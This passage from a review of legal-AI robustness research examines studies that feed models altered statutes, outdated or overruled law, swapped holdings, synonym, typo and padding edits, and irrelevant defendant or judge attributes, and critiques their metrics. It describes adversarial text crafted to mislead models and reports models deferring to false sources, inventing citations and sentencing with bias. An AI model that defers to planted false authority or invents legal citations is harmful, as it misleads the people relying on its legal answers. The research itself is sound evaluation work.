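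*TokenMem* (2026), a study of methods for feeding new knowledge into a fixed model, scores the same behaviour the opposite way. It uses medical passages written to support a wrong exam answer and counts a model as faithful when it follows them. Following the supplied text can be useful in law because the law changes after a model's training ends. In an example from Chinese consumer law in *Legal-R1* (2026), a model was asked for the text of one article. Working from memory, it produced an older version with no clause on personal information, but with retrieval it reproduced the current version. A model that always favoured its memory over the document would have rejected the correct text.

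Molfetta and colleagues can reply that they never told the models to obey the texts. Their prompt said to use them "when they are relevant and reliable" and to "remain alert to details that may be incomplete or misleading". Gemini evidently had other grounds for many of its answers, since it got 70.5% right with no text. Even if a quarter of its guesses were right by luck, it could answer about 61% of the questions without guessing. If it had kept those answers when given the texts, it would have scored at least 61%, instead of 14.0%.

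The reply is partly right, but a warning that a text may be misleading doesn't help much unless the reader can tell which part is misleading. It is also unclear whether Gemini should have trusted its memory. It was right 97.5% of the time with true texts and 70.5% of the time from memory, so using whatever text it is given is more accurate on average until about a third of the texts are altered (0.975 − 0.835 × 0.32 ≈ 0.705). A search tool working from an official database should return a much smaller share of altered texts, but an opponent who chooses the documents could alter more than a third, and the average accuracy would then offer no protection.

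The test also allowed only a letter as the answer, so the models could not say that the altered fishing regulation looked wrong and ask for the official text, as a careful lawyer might. Molfetta and colleagues had three newer models audit a sample of 100 questions, but the audit used the original acts, so it does not show which alterations changed the legal answer. The results are best read as measuring how readily models rely on an altered source, though in an unknown share of cases no reader could have detected the alteration from the text alone.

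### Two indices of deference

Molfetta and colleagues define two indices to summarise these results. Let N be a model's accuracy with no text, T its accuracy with true texts and A its accuracy with altered texts, all as fractions.

Citation Sycophancy Index (CSI) = 1 − (T − A) ÷ (1 − A)

Parametric Override Index (POI) = 1 − (N − A) ÷ (1 − A)

A low CSI is supposed to mean that a model's performance collapses when true authority is made false. GPT-OSS 120B has a CSI of 1 − (0.925 − 0.134) ÷ 0.866, or 0.087, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B. A low POI is supposed to mean that false authority displaces the model's parametric knowledge, which is what training stored in its parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has a POI of 1 − (0.467 − 0.318) ÷ 0.682, or 0.78, compared with 0.43 for GPT-OSS 120B.

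A little algebra shows what the indices measure. Both reduce to a ratio of error rates:

CSI = (1 − T) ÷ (1 − A)

POI = (1 − N) ÷ (1 − A)

So CSI falls whenever a model's accuracy on true texts improves, even if its performance on altered ones stays the same. Take two models that both score 13.4% on altered texts. If one scores 92.5% on true texts and the other 68.0%, their CSIs are 0.087 and 0.37, so the model that does worse on true texts appears about four times as resistant. A model that scored 100% on true texts and 99% on altered ones would get a CSI of zero, the worst possible value, despite near-perfect performance. POI has the same flaw, since it falls as a model's legal knowledge increases.

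### Whether larger models defer more

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more readily to false authority, partly on the evidence that CSI and POI fall as model size increases. But larger models also have more legal knowledge and do better with true texts, and both of these lower the indices automatically. Almost all of the gap between the CSI of GPT-OSS 120B (0.087) and that of Llama 3.1 8B (0.47) comes from GPT-OSS doing better with true texts. If GPT-OSS had done as well as Llama on the altered texts, its CSI would have risen only to 0.11.

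The accuracy figures on altered texts are fairer evidence, and they show no real drop in accuracy as models get larger within a family. Qwen3 improved from 17.7% to 20.3% when it doubled in size. GPT-OSS went from 13.7% to 13.4% with six times the parameters, a difference of three or four questions. Molfetta and colleagues emphasise that GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% while Qwen3 8B scored 20.3%, but those two models also differ in developer and training.

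Llama 3.1 has the best score on altered texts, but this may be partly because it reads poorly. It missed nearly a third of the answers when given the true texts, and a model that doesn't follow a document closely will also miss some of the misleading changes in it.

Part of the claim still holds. With no text supplied, GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-OSS 20B, and Gemini scored higher still, yet neither did better than GPT-OSS 20B on altered texts. Knowing the law better should make an altered regulation easier to spot, but in these models it didn't. This failure to benefit from size is worrying, but it isn't evidence that size makes deference worse.

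Molfetta and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason at length are better at producing reasons to accept a false text. They ran GPT-OSS at its low reasoning setting and limited Gemini to a similarly small amount of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what effect more reasoning would have. Running one model at several reasoning settings on the same altered texts would test the idea directly.

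### Whether law is worse than medicine

The other large claim is that this weakness is most acute in law. Medicine, on this view, rests on a stable physical reality, whereas legal truth depends on authority, so a model has less to hold on to when the authority is false. Molfetta and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams, with altered background passages. Their own results give the claim uneven support:

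| Model | Law, altered texts | Medicine, altered texts | Points lost from no text, law | Points lost from no text, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.7% | 11.0% | 26.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 18.9% | 29.8 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 11.9% | 14.9 | 50.7 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 19.5% | 13.0% | 33.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.7% | 51.5% | 40.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.4% | 54.8% | 49.2 | 29.3 |
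| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 18.8% | 56.5 | 68.1 |

Four of the seven models scored lower on altered medical texts than on altered legal ones. Compared with their scores when given no text, five of the seven, including Gemini, dropped more in medicine. Only the two GPT-OSS models were clearly more robust in medicine. The dose test used GPT-OSS 20B, whose medical accuracy fell from 65.2% to 50.5% while its legal accuracy fell much lower. With fully altered texts, Llama 3.1 would have shown the reverse.

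The two halves of the experiment also differ in ways unrelated to the nature of law. The legal prompt told the model to study how one act affects the other and to pay close attention to particular kinds of passage before it mentioned that details might mislead, while the medical prompt warned directly that the texts might be partly incorrect. The legal texts contained the answer, whereas the medical ones were machine-written background that improved scores by at most 3 points even when true. MedQA has been public since 2020, so models may have memorized its answers, while LEGAL-LINK-EU is new. The table does show that the scores of six of the seven models fell further in law than in medicine when altered texts replaced true ones. Much of that difference is because the true legal texts had helped the models so much.

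### Repealed, superseded and overruled law

Outside experiments, people are unlikely to alter a regulation to mislead a language model, and wrong citations are mostly to real laws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 numbered citations from 15 models, using another model as the judge and lawyers to verify a sample. Only 1.6% of the citations were to laws that don't exist, but 45.2% were to a real provision that didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 had 90.3% of its citations correct, compared with 23.1% for the weakest model. Retrieval doesn't necessarily remove this kind of error. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal tools with retrieval tend to cite genuine documents that are out of date or incomplete, because searching by similarity of wording doesn't check whether a rule is in force.

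Whether a legal text is out of date depends partly on the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority supports a claim only for a given jurisdiction, date and forum. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested how models handle the date, using 312 questions on German statutes. In one of their examples, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that has learned only the old rule will wrongly answer that the objection is invalid.

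In a contrasting example, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood sample from a driver who seems drunk, without asking the judge on duty. Today's code of criminal procedure lets the police do this in such traffic cases, but the amendment that allowed it took effect only in August 2017. The order was therefore unlawful, and a model that applies the current text gets the case wrong.

Prior and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did badly from memory on amendments made after their training. The researchers tested newer models, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, on cases under older law. Web search helped these models unreliably and led them to markedly favor recent provisions that didn't apply. Supplying only the versions of the law in force on the date of the facts helped with every type of question. Prior and colleagues also describe a study by Fang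 and colleagues, in which language models that rank search results moved passages up when they were given newer, invented publication dates, even though the text was otherwise unchanged.

Among other questions, Alrajeh asked models about an article of the Saudi data protection law that an amendment had repealed, and 2 of the 4 responses contained made-up content for the article. Four responses are too few to estimate a rate.

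In common-law systems the equivalent is an overruled precedent, a decision that a later court has said should no longer be followed. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) used 236 pairs of United States Supreme Court cases in which the later case expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full later opinion, typically around 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73.3% fully right and GPT-5 got 71.2%. GPT-5 did better on opinions since 1954 (82.5%) than on those before 1882 (35.3%), although the early group has only 17 pairs.

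Zhang and colleagues then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 correctly answered "true" 75.4% of the time and wrongly answered "false" in 55 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42.4% of the time and otherwise mostly answered "unknown". When they swapped the names to ask whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered "false" every time.

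Zhang and colleagues infer that the models use shallow rules, such as comparing dates, and don't understand the opinions. The swapped questions are weak evidence for this, because a model that always answered "false" would also score 100% on them. Qwen3 nearly did that, or at least almost never answered "true". It scored 1.3% on the first version and 97.5% on the swapped one. A better control would name an earlier case that the opinion cites with approval, so that a model couldn't rule out an overruling from the dates alone. The errors on the open question are stronger evidence. When asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925, which the opinion does not mention and could not have overruled.

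This experiment tests only whether a model notices an overruling that is stated in the opinion. A closer parallel to the wrong-statute attack would be to give the model just the overruled precedent, as a careless search might, and test whether the model applies it.

### When the governing authority is missing

A search can also return several cases that look relevant but not the one that matters. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) builds a test of this from CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from United States court opinions. In each passage, a judge cites a case and adds its holding (the point of law it decided) in brackets. CaseHOLD removes the holding and offers five candidates, the real one and four with similar wording from other citations.

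Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he also replaced the right holding with a similar one from an unrelated case, which made the sixth option correct. The sixth option indicates to the models that the right holding may be absent, which is close to the control that the exam questions with a missing answer lacked.

Demir tested model versions available in October 2026. Six were ordinary language models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their makers' ranges. He also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev was the most cautious of these four.

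| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Five of the six language models picked a wrong holding in most of the items where "none" was correct, so exam habits don't explain all the errors. The second column matters just as much, since a model could score zero in the first by always answering "none". Jev's caution partly reflects a tendency to answer "none" regardless, since it rejected the genuine holding in about one item in four. Among the language models, Gemini best distinguished the two situations, answering "none" in 62.2% of the items where that was right and 4.2% of those where it was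 wrong.

Most of the wrong choices look like real errors, because each replacement came from another case and Demir excluded those worded too much like the original. But two courts can state the same rule in different words, so a few of the replacements may be defensible readings of the passage. A lawyer would also look up the cited case, which the models could not do.

The models could have made up for some of that by remembering the cases. On a sample of 406 unaltered items, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time from the case citation alone, and a decision model called pplx-decider did so 71.2% of the time. Guessing would score 20%. But knowing the cases evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when the right holding is missing, since pplx-decider then picked a wrong one 56.5% of the time, far more often than Gemini.

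A model's stated confidence did not reveal its errors either. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna how sure it was of each answer, and its confidence averaged 91% on the items where it wrongly picked a holding. All the language models that could reason ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none. The test did not include the larger models that a law firm might pay for, so these rates may not carry over to them.

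Models invent precedents when they have no candidates to choose from and must supply the authority themselves. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked 21 models to recover case citations without any sources, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced some of the confident inventions but produced no more correct citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that such inventions now reach courts in filings by litigants and lawyers, and that judges use these models too. An invented case in a filing can then enter another model's prompt as supplied authority. Demir's test doesn't cover that situation, since every holding in it came from a real case, and he notes that overruled and non-existent authorities remain to be tested.

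## Changes to the facts that should not alter the answer

The worker in the factory fire committed the same crime whether the account says he "poured" the substance or "tipped" it, and whether or not the sun was shining. Edits like these change only the description of what happened, not the question or the law. A model's answer should stay the same as long as the edited account still describes the same events, but several of the published attacks may not meet that condition.

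### Eight edits to the facts

Hu and colleagues edited the facts of the LEVEN cases in eight ways and ran the same five models from 2023 and 2024. Three of the edits replace words with synonyms. One replaces a random ordinary word. The other two replace the words that express the constituent elements, such as those for the worker's breach of safety rules, one with everyday synonyms and the other with legal ones.

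Two more edits add the elements of a similar crime to the end of the facts, summarised from case facts in one version and from the statute in the other. The last three edits each add a scene-setting sentence: "It was a fine day", "It was a stormy day", or "It's a dark night, a perfect time for murder."

The table gives the PDR for each edit. A negative figure means that accuracy rose.

| Edit to the facts | Farui | GPT-3.5 | ChatGLM3 | Baichuan2 | LLaMA3 |
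|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word to everyday synonym | 0.24% | 0.00% | −0.54% | −0.64% | −1.33% |
| Element words to everyday synonyms | 0.47% | 0.75% | 1.77% | 0.51% | 1.33% |
| Element words to legal synonyms | 5.42% | 7.15% | 7.22% | 7.08% | 9.72% |
| Similar crime's elements, from case facts | 4.95% | 2.98% | 5.18% | 12.36% | 17.53% |
| Similar crime's elements, from the statute | 12.13% | 11.18% | 12.26% | 31.27% | 36.67% |
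| Fine day | 0.35% | 0.30% | −0.14% | 0.51% | −1.91% |
| Stormy day | 0.35% | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.15% |
| Perfect time for murder | 2.83% | 0.45% | 2.04% | 1.54% | 5.30% |

The top row is weak evidence of robustness, because swapping one random word is a very small edit to a whole case. The next two rows make a better comparison, because both edits target the element words and differ mainly in the kind of synonym. Everyday synonyms lower a model's accuracy by less than 2%, which could be run-to-run variation, while legal synonyms lower it by 5% to 10%.

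Hu and colleagues conclude from the changed answers that the models can't accurately tell legal concepts apart. But a model that couldn't distinguish two legal terms would give the same answer when one replaced the other. The changed answers fit at least as well with models that notice legal terms and respond to them. Whether those responses were wrong depends on what the new terms mean.

### When a synonym changes the crime

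Many words that are close in ordinary speech separate one crime from another in law. Chinese law treats stealing, snatching and robbing as three different crimes, though a thesaurus might list the verbs together. Suppose an edit to the factory fire case replaces "carelessly" with "heedless of the consequences". A reader could think that the worker foresaw the fire and let it happen, which Chinese law counts as intent. Arson would then be a reasonable answer, but it would still count as wrong under the answer key.

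Hu and colleagues knew of this danger and say they kept all the facts unchanged. Their legal experts supplied the synonyms, but dictionary synonyms can still differ in a particular case. The main paper doesn't describe lawyers reading the edited cases to confirm that the original answer still held.

A small share of faulty edits could produce the whole effect. If the legal synonyms changed the right answer in 7% of cases, and a model gave the new right answer each time, the PDR would be about 7% even though the model made no mistakes. The true share of faulty edits may be much lower. Lawyers who hadn't seen the originals could estimate it by labeling a few hundred edited cases.

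### Adding the elements of another crime

The doubt is greater for the edits that add elements, which also did the most damage. For the factory fire, the elements of arson taken from the statute would include intentionally setting a fire. The prompt presents this part of the text as the facts of the case, so the facts now include both that the worker skipped a safety precaution and that he set the fire on purpose. Arson is correct if the second statement is true. But the two accounts conflict, and a careful lawyer would ask which is true, while the model could only return the number of one crime.

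All five models lost more accuracy when the similar crime's elements appeared among the facts than when its statute appeared after the options, as in the wrong-statute attack. This suggests that the models read the added elements as facts. Baichuan2's PDR rose from 6.3% to 31.3% and Farui's from 2.9% to 12.1%, though ChatGLM3's barely changed (11.2% to 12.3%). A reader should give more weight to a sentence in the facts reporting that arson happened than to a statute listing what arson requires. The added text also differed in position and length, which may explain part of the gap.

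Some of the lost accuracy probably reflects error. Similar crimes share elements, so in many cases the added text may repeat what both crimes require. Arson and the safety offence, for example, both involve a threat to public security, and a model that switches to arson because the text mentions that threat has made a mistake. The published totals combine such cases with those where the added element does decide which crime was committed, so the 36.7% for LLaMA3 can't be read as a rate of legal error.

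The scenery sentences are safer to score. A bare mention of the weather rarely changes the crime, though a storm might offer another explanation for a fire. Adding the weather hardly changed the models' accuracy. The murder sentence adds an ominous mood but no fact about the worker. LLaMA3's accuracy was about 7% lower with the murder sentence than with the fine-day sentence, while GPT-3.5 showed no measurable difference. Changing the answer because of the murder sentence is an error in a case about a factory, but less clearly so in a homicide where the dispute is over whether the killing was planned.

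### Typing errors and padding

Researchers were attacking legal language models before chatbots became common. The earlier targets were classifiers, which sort documents into categories and don't write answers. They included models similar to LEGAL-BERT, a small model trained on legal text. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Raj and Devi that found models built for law especially vulnerable to changes in meaning and sentence structure.

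Typing errors are a cleaner test than synonyms, because a reader can usually recover the intended word. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, an ICML machine-learning workshop paper, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal tests overstate the models' ability because lawyers have already tidied up the questions. People who represent themselves in court write less orderly accounts, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant detail. To imitate such accounts, the researchers took 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection from 340 law exams, and tested three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

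They deleted a letter, swapped two letters or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, in every fourth, third or second word. Even a typo in every fourth word is more than most people make. In separate tests they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on each side of the question, or two between every sentence of the question and between the answer options. The scenery contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms, so none of it could be mistaken for a fact of the case.

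Accuracy generally fell under both kinds of edit, although more typos didn't always mean a lower score, and the ranking of the three models changed in every test. GPT-4.1-nano sometimes began its reply with "Likely a typo", so it had detected the errors. Lou and Shin chose filler remote from the dispute as the mildest case and expect irrelevant details from the dispute itself to do more harm. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, and in Hu and colleagues' test the sentence about murder did more harm than the one about a fine day.

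The sample is too small to support much more. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Comparing the same questions before and after an edit narrows the margin, but three models with similar scores could still change rank by chance. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. The padding test also removed all the line breaks, so that the model couldn't find the question by its layout. Unless the clean questions also had no line breaks, some of the drop may come from removing them. Testing the questions without line breaks or padding would separate the two effects.

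Ioannou and colleagues ran a larger test on the same exam collection, with 500 multiple-choice and 400 open questions in each of English and German. Before any attack, Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) got 48% of the English multiple-choice questions right, and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) got 74%. The researchers then inserted random letters into the questions for the newer model, with what they describe as a 30% chance at every character, which would add about two stray letters to a six-letter word.

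Badly garbling the text didn't change the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newer model, in English. In German, its accuracy fell by 4 percentage points from 51%, a difference of 20 questions that could partly be chance. Another Gemini model graded the answers to the open questions from 1 to 5, and the average grade fell by 0.12 in English and 0.43 in German.

These results don't contradict Lou and Shin's, because the models and the kinds of typo differ. GPT-4.1-nano is also one of the smallest models OpenAI sells. In the non-legal test described earlier, GPT-5.4 changed only about 2% of its decisions under surface noise, so spelling looks like a minor problem for stronger models and a larger one for cheap or small ones.

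### Paraphrase by machine

Ioannou and colleagues' other attack was much more harmful. They used BERT, an older language model that predicts which word fits a gap, to replace about 15% of the words in the exam questions. Both Gemini models did worse on the multiple-choice questions and worse still on the open ones. They conclude that changes to meaning harm these models' performance more than changes to spelling.

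They describe the replacements as semantically similar to the originals, but a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. "The buyer may withdraw" and "the seller may withdraw" both read naturally, but swapping one for the other in a contract exam question could reverse the answer. Anyone marking the edited question with the original answer key would then count a correct answer as wrong.

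Their non-legal tests give some sign that this happened. In one, the model has to say whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). After the word replacements, Gemini 1.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered "neutral" in most of the languages tested. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as the model retreating to a safe answer when uncertain. But replacing words in two related sentences will often make them unrelated, so that "neutral" is the correct answer.

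In another test, the model answered simple questions about a short passage. Its average grade in English fell from 4.94 to 3.88 out of 5 when the attack replaced 30% of the words. If the attack had replaced the name or date that a question asked for, no reader could have given the expected answer.

Scrambling letters, which preserves the facts, did little harm to Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance in English, while replacing words, which often changes the facts, did considerable harm. These results don't show that Gemini is robust to paraphrases that preserve meaning. A fair test would have one lawyer reword each question and a second confirm that the correct answer had not changed.

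### The defendant's sex and the judge's savings

Some facts are irrelevant because the law requires courts to ignore them. Neither the worker's sex or religion nor the judge's should affect the worker's sentence. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 such attributes. It shares several authors with the factory-fire study, including Yiran Hu.

The study started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. For each attribute, legal experts found or wrote a sentence stating it, then changed its value and left the rest of the case alone. The defendant might be male, female or non-binary, the presiding judge might have no savings or a million yuan, and the trial might or might not be broadcast online. The 161 values gave 177,100 versions. The model had to act as a judge and sentence the defendant. It received each version in a separate query, so it could not compare them.

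When both versions of a case include a sentence stating the defendant's sex, and only the stated sex differs, any effect of merely including the sentence cancels out. This is an advantage over comparing the original case with a version that adds the sentence.

The researchers also removed some cases in which an attribute was legally relevant. For instance, a defendant's occupation matters in a bribery case because only people in certain positions can commit some bribery offences.

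The paper's simplest measure is inconsistency, the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the attribute does. It reports results for 15 models run at temperature zero, mostly small or mid-sized ones released in 2024 and early 2025. Inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B. The text gives an average of over 15%, or around 18% of cases, but the figures in the table average 20.6%, or 15.0% without the two least stable models.

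Inconsistency overstates the effect of the attributes for two reasons. The model answers in months, so a change from 36 months to 37 counts as much as a change from 36 to 120. The measure also counts changes that would have occurred if the model had seen the same version twice. At temperature 1, where random sampling varies the wording, Phi-4's inconsistency rose from 17.3% to 76.5%, though the edits were the same. Hu, Xue and colleagues don't subtract the inconsistency that repeated runs of the same version would produce.

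Their measure of bias handles random variation better, because it looks for changes in a consistent direction. For each attribute they fit an equation of this form:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = constant + effect of the attribute + effect of the case + random error

The case effect accounts for everything that stays the same between versions, such as the seriousness of the crime. The attribute effect is then roughly the proportional change in the sentence, so an effect of −0.055 means a sentence about 5.4% shorter.

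Hu, Xue and colleagues tested 96 attribute values for each model and counted an effect if its p-value was below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in ten. About ten values per model should therefore meet this threshold by chance. LFM 40B had 12 biased attributes, close to that number, but the other 14 models had between 19 and 39, far more than chance would explain. This comparison assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when they use the same cases, but that is unlikely to account for a count as high as Phi-4's 39.

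The estimated effects on sentence length for four of the models show how much the direction varies:

| Change in the defendant | GLM-4 | GLM-4 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | −2.8% | +5.7% | +11.0% | +11.4% |
| Ethnic minority instead of Han | +1.7% | −8.7% | −10.4% | −11.8% |
| No savings instead of a million yuan | −5.4% | −11.1% | no clear effect | −4.7% |

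Hu, Xue and colleagues say that the models tend to mirror the biases of human courts, and that where the defendant's sex matters, they generally treat women more leniently. In this table, GLM-4 did, but the other three models gave women longer sentences. GLM-4 and GLM-4 Flash have opposite biases even though they come from the same company. A court that replaced one model with another could unintentionally reverse the bias.

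The judge's attributes are the clearest examples of irrelevant facts, since they have nothing to do with the crime and cannot legally justify a different sentence. GLM-4, GLM-4 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B all gave sentences 6% to 7% longer when the prompt said that the judge had no savings.

Other attributes are harder to classify. Two of the attributes that most often affected the sentence were the level of the court and whether the authorities had detained or otherwise restricted the defendant before trial. GLM-4 gave sentences about 7% longer in a high court than in a primary court. Higher courts tend to hear more serious cases, so the court's level is a statistical clue to the sentence. A judge with the full facts should ignore it, but a model asked to predict real sentences would be right to use it. The defendant's wealth is ambiguous in a different way, because a judge might properly show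 some leniency to someone who stole out of need.

Hu, Xue and colleagues also found that the more accurate models were more biased. LFM 40B had the largest average error in sentence length and the fewest biased attributes, while Phi-4 had the second-smallest error and the most biased attributes. They suggest that models learn the courts' biases along with their sentencing patterns. Random variation may also explain part of the pattern, because a model that answers erratically will be inaccurate, and the variation in its answers will hide any consistent bias.

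All 15 models were poor at sentencing. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months. By comparison, an 11% bias on a three-year sentence is about four months. Newer or larger models in the sample were not reliably less biased, but the sample contains few large models and only one built to reason at length, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. That model had one of the highest rates of inconsistency, at 55.1%, even at temperature zero.

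## Changes to the facts that should alter the answer

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score for invariance. Training a model only to resist edits could encourage this, because a model can keep its answers stable by ignoring the details of a case. Researchers therefore also test material edits, which should change the answer.

### Two edits to the factory fire

Chen and colleagues based their evaluation on both kinds of edit. Their label-changing edits alter an element of the crime (such as the conduct, the harm or an amount), the defendant's state of mind, or a circumstance such as self-defence or surrender to the police.

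A small edit to the facts can have a greater legal effect than a large one. Under the Chinese drug law that Chen and colleagues use as an example, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine normally carries up to three years in prison, while selling between 10 and 50 grams carries at least seven. Raising the amount from 9 grams to 11 therefore moves the defendant into the higher sentencing bracket, while raising it from 2 grams to 9 doesn't.

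The table shows how four imaginary models could respond to one edit of each kind. All four answered the original factory fire case correctly. "Accident" stands for negligently causing a serious accident.

| Model | Factory renamed | Fire set on purpose | Answer stays when it should | Answer changes when it should | New answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the facts properly | Accident | Arson | Yes | Yes | Yes |
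| Never changes its answer | Accident | Accident | Yes | No | No |
| Changes after any edit | Arson | Arson | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notices the edit, picks the wrong crime | Accident | Negligently causing a fire | Yes | Yes | No |

The second and third models each pass one half of the test and fail the other. The fourth passes both halves if the researcher checks only whether the answer changed.

### Counting changes or counting right answers

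Chen and colleagues state the right standard. If an edit τ changes the correct answer for case x to a new answer y_τ, the model should give f(τ(x)) = y_τ. But the formula for change alignment in their main text asks for less:

Align(f) = the average, over label-changing edits, of a quantity that is 1 when f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise

This measure counts any change in the answer, so the fourth model in the table gets full marks. It also gives zero to a model that answered "arson" both times, though that answer is correct after the edit.

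The appendix resolves this, since its stated purpose is to define the scores used in the results. It defines change alignment as an average score on label-changing edits, where each answer is compared to the updated list of applicable statutes. The "overall" score averages the match over two kinds of statute: specific provisions that define crimes and general provisions that apply to many crimes, such as the rule on surrender. The stricter "statute correctness" score requires the model's list to match the updated list exactly.

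### How GPT-5.2 responded

Without any added safeguards, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 0.72 overall, 0.74 on change alignment and 0.69 on statute correctness. The last score means it failed to list exactly the right statutes after about three in ten of the material edits.

Some of those failures may occur because the model is poor at listing general provisions, rather than because it overlooks the edits. On real, unedited judgments, the same model's F1 score, which penalises both missing and surplus statutes, was 76% for specific provisions but only 31% for general ones. A model that rarely lists the rule on surrender will also miss it when an edit adds a surrender. Counting only the pairs where the model got the original case right would separate the two problems.

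The test cases are also short and artificial. Chen and colleagues generated them from templates, and the cases average 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 for the real judgments. Some combine several edits. In one bribery case, an edit adds an intermediary, a purpose and a surrender, and the recorded legal effect is that the article on surrender now applies. A model could pass by spotting the surrender alone. The bundling also shows in a breakdown for LexGuard, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, where 16 of the 29 cases tagged as "noise" have a changed answer. The breakdown covers at most 296 of the 8,000 pairs in the data set. If the scores for GPT-5.2 rest on a similar number of pairs, they have a margin of error of about five points.

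In a separate test, GPT-5.2 had to select every statute that applied, or none, from groups that lawyers easily confuse, such as those on theft and fraud. When at least one did apply, it selected exactly the right statutes 58.6% of the time. It left out an applicable statute in 39.4% of cases and chose an inapplicable one in 6.4%, with about 4% of answers containing both errors. In roughly 35% of cases, its only error was leaving out a statute, so it seldom mistook one crime for a similar one. The four-option questions used by Hu and colleagues could not have revealed this tendency to omit statutes, because the model had to pick a crime every time.

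### Guilty cases with innocent counterparts

Changing a material fact can also mean that the defendant committed no crime. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of cases under 261 Chinese criminal charges. One case in each pair comes from a real conviction in CAIL2018, and the other changes one decisive condition so that the charge fails. The model reads the facts and a named charge, then decides whether the facts establish the charge.

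The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the innocent versions. It first removed any hint of the verdict from the original facts, then looked for a way to defeat the charge. In 35.7% of the final pairs, an element of the crime is missing, for instance because the defendant didn't know that the goods were stolen. In 17.8%, the defendant acted in self-defence or to avert a danger. In the other 46.5%, the defendant isn't responsible, because of age, mental illness or an unavoidable mistake about the law.

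The new facts had to excuse every act that could support the charge. A self-defence story had to involve an attack that was still under way, since a later attack can't justify an earlier injury. The instructions also banned phrases such as "not guilty", which would have revealed the answer. After an automated check, two criminal-law students independently reviewed each of 12,564 pairs and a law professor settled their disagreements, leaving 11,478 pairs.

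Wang and colleagues tested the base model of Qwen3-8B (2025), which has had no chatbot training. It convicted in both versions of 624 of the 1,147 pairs set aside for development (54%). The rate depended heavily on the kind of defence. If these pairs have the same mix of defences as the full set, as the researchers intended, the model convicted both times in about 37% of the pairs with a missing element, 54% of those where the defendant wasn't responsible, and 91% of those involving self-defence or danger.

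The wording of the task may explain part of the 91%. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence has still done what the definition of the crime describes, so a model could call the charge "established" and treat the defence as a separate matter. But that can't explain why Qwen3-8B still found the charge established in 93.8% of cases when Wang and colleagues replaced the facts with a single sentence saying that the defendant was accused of the crime. With the full accounts, the figure was 97.7%.

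Wang and colleagues call this tendency guilty bias, but its direction can depend on the prompt. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested Qwen2.5-7B (2024) on an earlier set of Chinese convictions and versions rewritten to make the defendants innocent. With a plain prompt, the model convicted 29.6% of the innocent defendants and the same share of the guilty ones, so it leaned towards acquittal and the decisive facts did not affect its overall conviction rate. When the prompt had it extract the elements of the crime and then reason in three steps, it convicted 96.1% of the guilty but also 53.2% of the innocent. A test using only innocent defendants would therefore favour the plain prompt, even though the model could not distinguish them from the guilty with that prompt.

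### What editing the model achieved

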